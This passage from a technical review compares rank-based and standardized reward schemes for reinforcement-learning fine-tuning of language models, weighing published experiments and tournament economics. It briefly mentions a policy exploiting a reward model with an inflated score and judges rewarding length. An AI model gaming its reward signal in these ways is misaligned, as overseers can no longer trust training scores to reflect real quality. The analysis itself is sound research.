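The behavior is also less harmful than it looks. If every response the policy can currently produce is bad, moving from the worst toward the least bad is an improvement. Subtracting a pass mark of 6 from each grade, instead of the group's mean, would not change this on average, because a pass mark is a fixed baseline and any fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Averaged over many groups, the two methods give the same update up to a constant factor, and otherwise differ only in noise.

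The evidence on that noise conflicts. Niu and colleagues replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5 on problems marked right or wrong. Performance dropped significantly, and accuracy declined late in training. Yet Nie and colleagues found advantages of 1 and −1 so successful, and these are just the advantages from a 0.5 baseline, doubled. The two studies used different models, data and group sizes (four for Nie, eight for Niu), so neither result settles the matter.

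A standard does change the average update when it determines the reward itself. If a response earns 1 for reaching grade 6 and 0 otherwise, both groups in the example have tied rewards and produce no update. This is probably right for the good group because, as in Glaser's successful course, little remains to learn except matters of taste, which ranking would amplify. It is a serious loss for the bad group, because the policy gets no guidance until it happens to produce an acceptable response. Ranking is therefore most useful on prompts where the policy always fails but some failures are worse than others.

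Ranks only compare the responses in the group. Suppose eight answers to a medical question all recommend an unsafe dose, and the right answer is to ask a pharmacist. If each response had its own parameter and the eight were equally likely, a small update would leave the total probability of all other responses almost unchanged, because the eight advantages sum to zero. The policy would become more likely to recommend the least dangerous dose, but hardly more likely to suggest asking a pharmacist. In a real model, where responses share parameters, the update might make that suggestion more or less likely.

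### What economists know about paying by rank

Employers also reward people by rank, for example when several managers compete for one promotion. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analyzed this in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). In their model, a worker's output is effort plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the larger of two prizes, W₁ instead of W₂. If worker 1's effort exceeds worker 2's by *d*, a small increase in worker 1's effort raises that worker's expected pay at the rate

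$$(W_1 - W_2)\,h(d)$$

where *h* is the probability density of the difference between the two workers' luck. Each worker adds effort until this rate equals the cost of a little more effort. Lazear and Rosen show that for workers who don't mind risk, a suitable gap between the prizes produces the same efficient effort as pay in proportion to output. The employer needs to observe only who did better. Any luck that affects both workers equally, such as a bad year for the whole industry, cancels out of the comparison, just as a prompt's offset does.

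The formula also describes ranked advantages in a group of two, where the gap between the prizes is 4. If each score has normal noise with standard deviation 1, h(0) is 0.28, so a lead of 0.1 gives an average advantage of 0.11, as before. If a response is already 3 points ahead, improving it by 0.1 raises its expected advantage by only 0.012. Contests between unequal opponents give both sides weak incentives, and ranks likewise give little reward for improving a response that already wins.

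Noise also weakens the incentive, because it lowers h(0). An employer can offset this by widening the gap between the prizes. A trainer who ranks responses uses the same gap for every prompt, so the average pull toward better responses is weakest where the reward model is noisiest.

In *Grading Exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos studied students who care about their rank in class. They found that broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate more work than exact scores. When a strong student would beat a weak one even without studying, exact scores give the strong student no reason to study. With broad grades, that student has to work to earn an A and stay visibly ahead. They also proved that fixed grade boundaries motivate better than a curve, provided that students' scores are independent. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt, the scores for that prompt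 are not independent, and a curve removes the shared error.

The analogy with tournaments holds only in part, because the same parameters produce all eight responses. A response doesn't choose how hard to try, know what the prizes are or lose anything by coming last, and the policy gets better when one response shows how to improve the others. Independently sampled responses also can't sabotage each other or agree to slack off, as people in real tournaments can. The two settings do share a derivative, since a worker in Lazear and Rosen's model takes the rival's effort as given and the policy gradient holds the opposing policy fixed. Their formula therefore describes how strongly ranks pull on a response, but results about motivating people, such as the case for broad grades, don't apply.

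### Keeping correctness in the reward

For problems with known answers, Niu and colleagues combine a standard with a ranking. Their method, RLRR (short for reinforcement learning with relative rewards), gives a response with rank *ρ* the reward

$$s = s_{\text{rule}} + \tau \tanh\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

The correctness score s_rule is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best response has rank 1, and ρ_max is the rank of the worst response in the group. With τ = 0.1, the value Niu and colleagues used, the ranking adds at most 0.1, so a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one.

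In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the ranking then hardly matters. The standardized advantages are between 0.97 and 1.01 for the right answers and between −0.95 and −1.05 for the wrong ones. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, however, only the ranking makes their rewards differ. If the trainer standardizes, τ cancels in these groups, as the length penalty did for Arora and Zanette, so even a tiny bonus produces full-sized advantages.

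To keep the ranking from discouraging right answers or encouraging wrong ones, Niu and colleagues limit the advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{clip}} = \begin{cases} \max(A_i,\,-0.001) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(A_i,\,0.001) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

These are the results for a group of eight with no ties in rank:

| Rank | Bonus | Standardized advantage | After limits, all right | After limits, all wrong |
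|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.076 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.054 | −0.13 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.032 | −0.71 | −0.001 | −0.71 |
| 7 | 0.014 | −1.20 | −0.001 | −1.20 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.58 | −0.001 | −1.58 |

Niu and colleagues chose the hyperbolic tangent to favor top-ranked responses, but in a group of this size it gives first and second place nearly the same value. Most of the differences are further down the ranking.

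With the limits, the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero. The imbalance also doesn't average out over many groups, whereas the effect of using a pass mark as a baseline would. Training on a group of right answers moves probability to those answers from responses outside the group, and training on a group of wrong answers moves it the other way. The standard therefore determines whether an answer is reinforced or discouraged, and the ranking determines how strongly.

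Two ablations support this division of labor. When Niu and colleagues stopped placing right answers above wrong ones, the average score over six benchmarks fell from 47.1 to 45.7. Large values of τ, which let the ranking dilute the correctness score, also lowered performance, but the limits on the advantages made the drop smaller.

RLRR has a small equating problem of its own. Its ranking model takes four responses at a time, so Niu and colleagues split a group of eight into two sets, rank each set, and then merge them, giving priority to correctness and length. Among answers that are equal on both, the best of one set ties with the best of the other. This treats the sets as equivalent groups, which is fair on average because the same policy wrote both, but sets of four can differ a lot by chance. In three of every seven random splits, the two best responses land in the same set, and the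 second-best then ranks below a worse response, the best of the other set.

The method also depends on a reliable check of correctness. An answer that is correct by luck, with reasoning that contradicts it, gets the same protection as a sound one. Poems and advice have no correctness score to protect, so Niu and colleagues use ranks alone for them.

### Stored responses as a scale

Early educational testers built scales for qualities that no one could count. Moses recounts that in 1910 Edward Thorndike had competent judges rank samples of children's handwriting, then averaged the rankings into a scale. The scale ran from the best writing anyone could expect of a pupil to writing "so bad as to be intolerable". A teacher could then grade a new page by finding the samples closest to it in quality.

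*RankBuffer* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended prompts. For each prompt, the method stores a short list of anchor responses in order of quality, starting with four. Each new response then goes through these steps:

1. A language model judge reads the prompt, a set of weighted criteria, the ordered anchors and one new response, and decides where the response belongs among the anchors.
2. If two or more new responses land between the same anchors, the judge ranks them against one another.
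3. The method joins these local rankings into a complete order of the group's eight responses.
4. The response in position *q*, counting from 0 for the worst to 7 for the best, gets the reward −1 + 2q/7, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. GRPO then standardizes the rewards.

The anchors change during training. A response that beats every anchor can become the new top anchor, and one that loses to every anchor can become the new bottom one. Each pass through the data adds at most one anchor at each end. When three or more responses fall between the same two anchors, a middle one becomes an anchor too. An inner anchor is dropped after three passes in which no response lands next to it.

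The anchors help the judge sort the group, but the final reward is still a rank within that group. If every response to a prompt improves by the same amount, they all move up among the anchors while their order and rewards stay the same.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for four passes. A larger Qwen model judged the responses, and the same model later scored the four benchmarks of conversation and writing, so the scores partly reflect how well each policy learned that judge's tastes. The initial anchors came from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses from various models. These are the average scores:

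| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0 |
| Separate scores from 0 to 10, Dr. GRPO | 45.6 |
| Separate scores from 0 to 10, GRPO | 53.1 |
| Separate scores from 0 to 10, DAPO | 53.4 |
| Number of wins over seven fixed Nectar responses | 51.6 |
| Comparison of every pair in the group | 57.7 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 |

RankBuffer beat the best method with separate scores by 3.8 points. It used 89 million tokens for judging, while GRPO used 25 million and comparing every pair used 201 million.

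This is evidence for letting a judge compare responses side by side, but not for rank normalization itself. The judge in the GRPO run scored each response alone and often gave several the same grade, while RankBuffer's judge compared each response with others. Isolating the effect of ranks would require ranking the separate scores or spacing the comparative judge's verdicts differently. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation and also changes how response length affects the update, differs from GRPO by 7.5 points. How a method scales its rewards can therefore matter more here than the whole difference between GRPO and RankBuffer.

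Other ablations show that the anchors' text and the tie-breaking both matter. When the judge saw only the anchors' labels and not their text, the score on one benchmark fell from 82.8 to 51.9. When responses between the same two anchors shared their average rank, the overall average fell from 57.3 to 54.3. Broad grades might motivate the students in Dubey and Geanakoplos's model, but a policy doesn't need motivating, and ties only remove information from its reward.

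*RankBuffer* also tested whether the anchors should change at all. One pair of runs started from the Nectar responses. Another started from the policy's own first responses, which the judge had ranked. In each pair, one run kept updating the anchors and the other froze them after the first pass:

| Initial anchors | Updated throughout | Frozen after the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar responses | 57.3 | 55.0 |
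| The policy's own responses | 55.3 | 56.5 |

Updating the anchors helped with one set and hurt with the other. Once the policy writes better responses than those in Nectar, it needs new anchors at the top, which could explain the gain of 2.3 points. It's less clear why updating would hurt when the anchors come from the policy itself. A judge that never made mistakes would put the eight responses in the same order whatever the anchors were, so these differences can come only from the judge's accuracy or from chance. The table gives one result per setting, and the effect of chance may be large. With the policy's own responses as updated anchors, the average was 55.7 for two initial anchors, 55.3 for four and 57.2 for seven.

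The reward based on wins over seven fixed Nectar responses is the only one in the comparison that uses a fixed scale of stored responses, much like a coarse reference quantile. It scored below ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that the policy soon beat most or all of the seven, which left many responses with equal rewards. By the end of training, responses that the policy had written and that had beaten every earlier anchor made up 82% of RankBuffer's anchors in the top tenth of the scale. (The method with seven fixed responses is an adaptation of *RRC*, which takes its anchors from the reference policy.)

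A trainer could still use fixed anchors to measure progress and leave the reward as a group rank. The share of new responses that beat the best original anchor shows whether the policy is improving on a prompt, which the ranks alone can't show. Comparing that share between prompts raises the equating problem again, because the best anchor for one prompt may be a superb poem while the best anchor for another is a program that doesn't run. The anchors would work like common test questions only if someone had graded them all against the same standard.

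## Training runs with and without ranking

To test whether ranking helps, a researcher would train the same policy twice with the same prompts, reward model and optimizer, changing only the rule that turns scores into advantages. The researcher would also need to match the size of the updates or compare the runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise the run with larger updates can look better because it has moved further from that model. The published experiments each meet some of these conditions, but several introduce ranking along with a new reward model or a different training algorithm.

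### Summaries and chat

Choi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, once with GRPO's standardized advantages and once with ranks from 2 to −2. Both methods used 128 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The policies learned to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or to answer chat prompts from UltraChat. QRM, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored the smallest policy's responses on UltraChat. Skywork, an open reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scored the responses in all other settings.

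GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses, in random order, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most of the five criteria won the comparison. A response could therefore win the comparison on coherence, complexity and verbosity even if it was less helpful and less correct.

The judge compared the policies at eight or ten points during training and at three sampling temperatures, which control how random the responses are. Of the 168 win rates for the ranked policies, the lowest is 0.46 and the highest is 0.62, and 22 are below 0.50. These are the averages:

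| Policy | Task | Average over training | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Summaries | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 4B | Summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 8B | Summaries | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The ranked policy has a small lead in most settings. The smallest lead, 0.51, is in the only setting that did not use the Skywork reward model, so almost all the evidence for ranking here comes from that one model. For the 4B policy, the lead on summaries fell from an average of 0.55 in the first half of training to 0.51 in the second.

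The ranked policies also earned higher average raw rewards throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. They did so even though the ranked runs never used the sizes of those rewards.

In one test, Choi and colleagues trained the 1.7B model to follow instructions and evaluated it on IFEval, which uses a program rather than an AI judge to check whether a response obeys rules such as avoiding commas. At every sampling temperature, the ranked policy reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints. However, the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its IFEval score, so both sets of scores are probably somewhat inflated.

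### Better order or bigger steps

The paper's main claim about efficiency is that ranking reaches GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. The 1.7B runs lasted 500 steps, the 8B runs 200, and the 4B runs roughly 250:

| Policy and task | Step at which ranking matched GRPO's final reward | Win rate of that checkpoint over the final GRPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summaries | 250 | 0.52 |
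| 4B, summaries | 125 | 0.50 |
| 4B, chat | 175 | 0.52 |
| 8B, summaries | 100 | 0.52 |
| 8B, chat | 125 | 0.53 |

Ranking took about half as many steps as GRPO on summaries and about two thirds as many on chat. The last column shows that the two methods' responses were about equally good at the same reward. If ranking taught the policy something that standardizing misses, its responses might have been better. Ranking seems to have produced a similar policy in fewer steps, which larger updates would also do.

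Choi and colleagues connect the faster progress to larger gradients and a faster rise in KL divergence. None of their experiments removes the difference in step size. They did not standardize the ranks, tune GRPO's learning rate separately or plot reward against KL divergence.

Their stopping rule also favors the ranked policy. They set a KL budget only to decide how long to train models of different sizes. For the 4B and 8B models, they stopped training when the ranked policy's divergence reached the level that the 1.7B model had reached after 500 steps. They compared GRPO at the same step, when it had diverged less from the reference policy. GRPO might have caught up if it had trained longer and used the same KL budget.

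A rough calculation suggests that the two rules differ mostly in scale when the eight scores in a group follow a normal distribution. The ranked advantages are then about 1.25 times the standardized ones, with only slightly different relative spacing, and the two have an average correlation of 0.95. In the earlier group where an exploit scored 50 and the other scores were between 0 and 0.6, the correlation is only 0.58, so the choice of rule matters much more.

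Whether the gain came from order therefore depends partly on how often Skywork gave extreme scores within a group. A trainer can check this by computing both sets of advantages from an existing run's scores before switching to ranks. If the two sets nearly always correlate at 0.95, changing the learning rate or β is probably a simpler experiment.

### Ranked scores and a better reward model

Niu and colleagues provide a comparison in which larger steps can't explain the gain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended writing with GRPO, in groups of eight, using two existing reward models with 8 billion parameters each. One run used each model's raw scores, and another converted the same scores to ranks from 1 to 0. A third approach used a new reward model that reads several responses together and outputs their order. They evaluated all of these on WritingBench, where an open critic model grades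 the writing:

| Reward used in training | Raw scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| New ranking model | — | 81.33 |

(The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 70.06, and a version with supervised fine-tuning scored 70.90.)

Converting scores to ranks added 0.76 points with Skywork and 1.59 with URM. If the ranked runs kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, their advantages had the same mean square as in the raw-score runs. If they dropped it, the advantages were about a third as large. Either way, ranking did not make the updates bigger, so these results are better evidence than the larger GOPO experiment that order and spacing have an effect.

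The evidence is still thin. Ranking helped in all six writing domains with both reward models, by 0.13 to 1.83 points. But the six results in each comparison come from the same two trained policies, so they are not independent, and a different random seed could change all of them. Patel and colleagues also got a gain of about this size from pass marks under a noisy judge, without using ranks.

Niu and colleagues attribute the benefit of ranking partly to the unstable range of reward-model scores, but GRPO already corrects for that by standardizing scores. Their other reason, that one extreme score can distort the advantages of the rest of the group, could explain a gain over GRPO.

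Replacing the ranked URM scores with the new ranking model's orderings added another 6.62 points, four times as much as ranking the URM scores had. Both runs used ranks, so this gain reflects the combined effect of a different reward model, different training data and a different way of reading the responses, not the value of rank normalization. Niu and colleagues trained the ranking model on responses that models of various sizes had written to 10,000 prompts, while they used Skywork and URM, both general-purpose models, unchanged.

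A test without reinforcement learning supports the idea that the ranking model is simply a better judge of writing. Qwen3-1.7B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose the one it rated best. The ranking model consistently chose better responses than Skywork did. To separate the benefit of comparing responses side by side from the benefit of the training data, the researchers would need an ordinary reward model trained on the same ranked examples. The comparison between RankBuffer and separate grades leaves a similar ambiguity.

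For 100 training steps, runs with the ranking model took 79.1 hours of GPU time, compared with 85.5 for an ordinary reward model and 72.8 for a program that only checks answers. The ranking model took less time than the ordinary reward model because it reads four responses in one pass instead of scoring each one separately.

### Smaller and less clear gains on mathematics

For mathematics, Niu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO trained only on whether answers were right or wrong. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning, and averaged seven benchmarks:

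| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8 |
| GRPO | 31.3 |
| DAPO | 31.2 |
| Ranks from an ordinary reward model | 31.9 |
| Ranks from the new ranking model | 32.1 |

In mathematics, GRPO added 8.5 points, and the ranking method with an ordinary reward model added another 0.6. The better judge added only 0.2 more, compared with nearly 7 points in writing. This may be because the answer check already separates right answers from wrong ones, which is the most important part of the order, so the reward model only ranks answers that are equally right or wrong.

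Even the 0.6 includes effects other than ranking. GRPO's reward did not measure the quality of the reasoning, while the ranking method added a reward model, a preference for shorter correct answers and limits on the advantages. In the earlier experiment with a random order, most of the gain over GRPO remained without any information from the ranking model.

The method's largest gains came from logic puzzles. In these runs, the policies were versions of Qwen and Llama that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses, and the training prompts included both mathematics and logic. Niu and colleagues tested two forms of their reward, one that adds the ranking bonus to a correctness score and one that uses only the rank:

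| Policy and test | GRPO | DAPO | Correctness plus ranks | Ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 53.4 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, logic | 12.5 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8B, mathematics | 62.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8B, logic | 54.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

The 1.5B model scored nearly twice as high on logic with a reward that combined correctness and ranks as it did with GRPO. But DAPO, which uses no ranks and samples until every group has both right and wrong answers, gave the 8B model most of the same improvement on logic. Training with ranks only scored slightly below DAPO on both 8B averages. This fits the idea that much of the benefit on problems with known answers comes from making better use of groups that would otherwise produce no update.

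Another mathematics experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of ranks. Niu and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained on the reward model's output. With raw scores, performance fell on some benchmarks, while ranks gave more consistent gains. The ranking model did best again. They also added their method to CISPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that use groups of responses, and the average over five benchmarks rose from 36.1 to 37.1 in both cases. This result shows that the full method works outside GRPO, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ranks from that of the other parts.

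### Win rates at equal KL divergence

Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model avoids favoring a method just because it moves away from that model faster. To compare reference quantiles this way, Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S with several values of β, from 0.01 to 0.09, and plotted each policy's win rate over the starting model against its KL divergence. The better method has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

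One baseline was PPO on raw scores, which used the same optimizer, policy and underlying reward model but did not convert the scores to quantiles. Training on quantiles gave a higher win rate than this baseline on dialogue but not on summaries. On helpful dialogue, it also gave a higher average score from the larger judge model. The average is a useful check because quantile training directly optimizes a win rate, and could have raised it through many narrow wins without improving the average.

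This is good evidence that quantiles can be better than raw scores, but the raw-score run did not correct for differences in scale between prompts. Some or all of the gain could come from that correction, which standardizing also makes. The judge also weakens the evidence, because it was a larger PaLM-2 model trained on the same preference data as the reward model and may share some of its mistakes.

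The other baselines, IPO and two versions of best-of-N distillation, have nearly the same ideal policies as quantile training, so a lead over them probably reflects how close each algorithm gets to its ideal policy. It can't show that ranks are a better objective than scores, because all these methods depend on ranks or comparisons.

The comparison with GRPO comes closest to testing ranking against standardizing, and it showed little difference. At the same KL divergence, quantile training and GRPO had similar ordinary win rates, and both came close to best-of-N sampling, which is nearly optimal by this measure. Quantile training did better when the judge compared the best of four responses, but that version used an exponential transformation designed for best-of-four comparisons.

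For this test, Balashankar and colleagues sampled all of GRPO's responses from a fixed starting policy, in groups of 100, and limited training to two passes through the prompts. This kept the total number of scored responses similar to that of quantile training, which drew 100 reference responses per prompt and then trained for about 80 passes. GRPO normally samples from the policy as it improves, so the result doesn't show how a full GRPO run would compare.

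When a comparison controlled for KL divergence, ranks clearly improved on raw scores but did only about as well as GRPO, which standardizes rewards. This weakens the case for replacing standardizing with ranks. The reference quantiles also require generating and scoring 100 responses per prompt, which took an estimated 29% of the total training time, although a trainer only has to do it once.

### Quantile rewards on stored responses

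Matrenok and colleagues tested quantile rewards without sampling new responses during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets of chat prompts, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Every method got its signal from the same reward model, ArmoRM, except where UltraFeedback's original preference labels were used:

- **DPO and SimPO** learned which of two responses was better. SimPO also adjusts for response length and drops the reference policy.
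- **REBEL** learned the difference between the two responses' raw scores.
- **QRPO** learned each response's reference quantile.

Each method got 225 training runs across the chat and coding tasks, so that none would win merely because the researchers had tuned it more carefully. They chose the best policy on validation prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. These are the win rates over a GPT-4 Turbo model, corrected for response length:

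| Policy and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO had the highest score or tied for it in all four settings. It led the next-best method by 1.4 and 2.8 points in the two Llama settings, but by only 0.4 and 0 in the two Mistral settings. Without the correction for length, DPO beat QRPO in both Mistral settings.

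REBEL is the most relevant baseline because it uses the size of score differences. QRPO beat it by 3.7 to 10.3 points. But REBEL also learns from pairs of responses, while QRPO learns from one response at a time and uses an exact normalizing constant. The two methods would be more similar if REBEL used differences between quantiles instead of raw scores.

The successful chat runs used little information about rank. For Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues compared each training response with a single response from the reference policy, so the quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.003, the largest value they tried for QRPO when comparing the methods on chat, the target made a winning response 333 times as likely as under the reference policy and a losing one practically impossible. For UltraFeedback, they used three reference responses, which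 allowed four possible rewards. The good results show that a coarse comparison can be enough, but they give little evidence about the value of a finer ranking.

When the training responses came from the reference policy itself, adding more reference responses made the quantiles more precise and steadily raised the trained policy's average reward in tests with Llama on Magpie-Air. This comparison changed only the number of reference scores, so it is fairly good evidence that finer ranks carry useful information. It doesn't show whether finer ranks are more useful than the original scores.

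The best source of training responses depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's own responses gave better results than those of a stronger model, even with relatively few reference scores. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all, and the policy's own responses needed many reference scores to come close.

### Programming and response length

Programming problems have a natural graded reward, the share of test cases that a program passes. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on LeetCode problems, with 20 reference responses per problem. The table gives the average share of tests passed, with the standard deviation over three rounds of sampling from the trained policy:

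| Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, about one and a half times the combined standard deviation. The standard deviations don't include differences between training runs, because training each policy several times would have taken too much compute. The lead therefore suggests that QRPO is better than DPO but doesn't establish it.

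Matrenok and colleagues attribute DPO's shortfall to the information it loses when it reduces two pass rates to a preference. That explanation is doubtful because REBEL kept the exact difference between the pass rates and still did 4.1 points worse than DPO. Either the method of fitting the policy matters more than the amount of information in the reward, or the raw differences were harmful and converting them to ranks helped. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

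Reward training often makes models wordier, because reward models and human judges tend to favor longer answers. To look for this, Matrenok and colleagues compared the length of each policy's responses with the log of how much more likely training had made them. In the Llama policies trained on Magpie-Air, longer responses had gained more probability than shorter ones under DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO's responses were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed almost no such trend.

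Ranking can't explain the difference, since REBEL uses raw scores. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that DPO and SimPO lose ArmoRM's built-in correction for length when they turn its scores into binary preferences. But QRPO's reward was also binary here, because it used one reference response. The difference may come more from comparing a training response with a typical response from the reference policy than from keeping the scores.

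The reduced length bias also did not guarantee short answers. With Llama and UltraFeedback, QRPO's win rate was 65.6% before the length correction and 49.8% after. A drop that large usually means the judge was rewarding long responses. For DPO in the same setting, the correction raised the win rate from 34.3% to 39.4%.

### Counting comparisons within a group

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, tested group ranks with reward models of different quality. Their method, GPRS, gives each response the share of its group that scores no higher:

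$$B(x,y)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}\{r(x,y)\ge r(x,y_i)\}$$

It then subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. With eight responses and no ties, the advantages run from 0.44 to −0.44.

They trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on a dataset of conversations with human preferences, using reward models of four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. GRPO's win rate varied considerably with the reward model. GPRS did better than GRPO and was more consistent across the four sizes, as we would expect if small reward models order responses roughly correctly but distort the gaps between their scores.

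These results complicate the idea that Choi and colleagues' gains came from larger updates. In a group of eight, GPRS advantages have a root mean square of 0.29, less than a third of GRPO's. If ranks helped only by making updates larger, GPRS should have made slower progress than GRPO at the same settings. Yet both studies reported an improvement, even though they scaled their ranks in opposite directions.

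But smaller advantages help when the reward model is poor. With Adam and an unchanged β, they act like a KL penalty about 3.5 times as strong, so the policy stays closer to the model it started from and has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The consistency of GPRS could therefore come from ranks, from the stronger effective KL penalty, or from both. Running GRPO with a larger β on the smallest reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

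Zhu and colleagues also report results similar to or better than those of group standardization on reasoning problems. Their formula treats ties differently from midranks, which changes the objective. Every right answer gets B = 1 and every wrong one gets the share of the group that is wrong, so the gap between them equals the share that is right. In large groups, the average update is then p∇p, the gradient of p²/2. Midranks would give equal weight to a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time and one that it solves half the time, but GPRS gives the first a fifth of the weight of the second, so it concentrates on easier problems.

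Zhu and colleagues also prove a stronger result than beating the previous policy. Under idealized conditions, with unlimited responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the win rate over the original model never falls from one update to the next. The proof requires a modified reward that weights each response in the comparison by its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, so that the group rank estimates the reference quantile. The simpler formula above omits these weights and does not have this guarantee.

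### What the comparisons held fixed

The table lists what the ranked and unranked runs had in common, and what else could explain a difference between them:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed along with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, ranks and GRPO | Policy, prompts, reward model, group size, learning rate, number of steps | Size of the advantages, KL divergence |
| Niu and colleagues, writing with existing reward models | Policy, reward model, group size | Possibly the size of the advantages, which ranking did not increase |
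| Niu and colleagues, mathematics | Policy, prompts, answer check | An added reward model, a preference for short answers, limits on the advantages |
| Balashankar and colleagues, quantiles and PPO on raw scores | Policy, reward model, optimizer, KL divergence | Differences in reward scale between prompts |
| Balashankar and colleagues, quantiles and GRPO | Starting policy, KL divergence, approximate number of scored responses | Training algorithm, number of passes through the prompts |
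| Matrenok and colleagues, QRPO and REBEL | Starting policy, prompts, reward function, tuning budget | Training loss, use of single responses instead of pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPRS and GRPO | Policy, reward model at each size | Size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty, treatment of ties |
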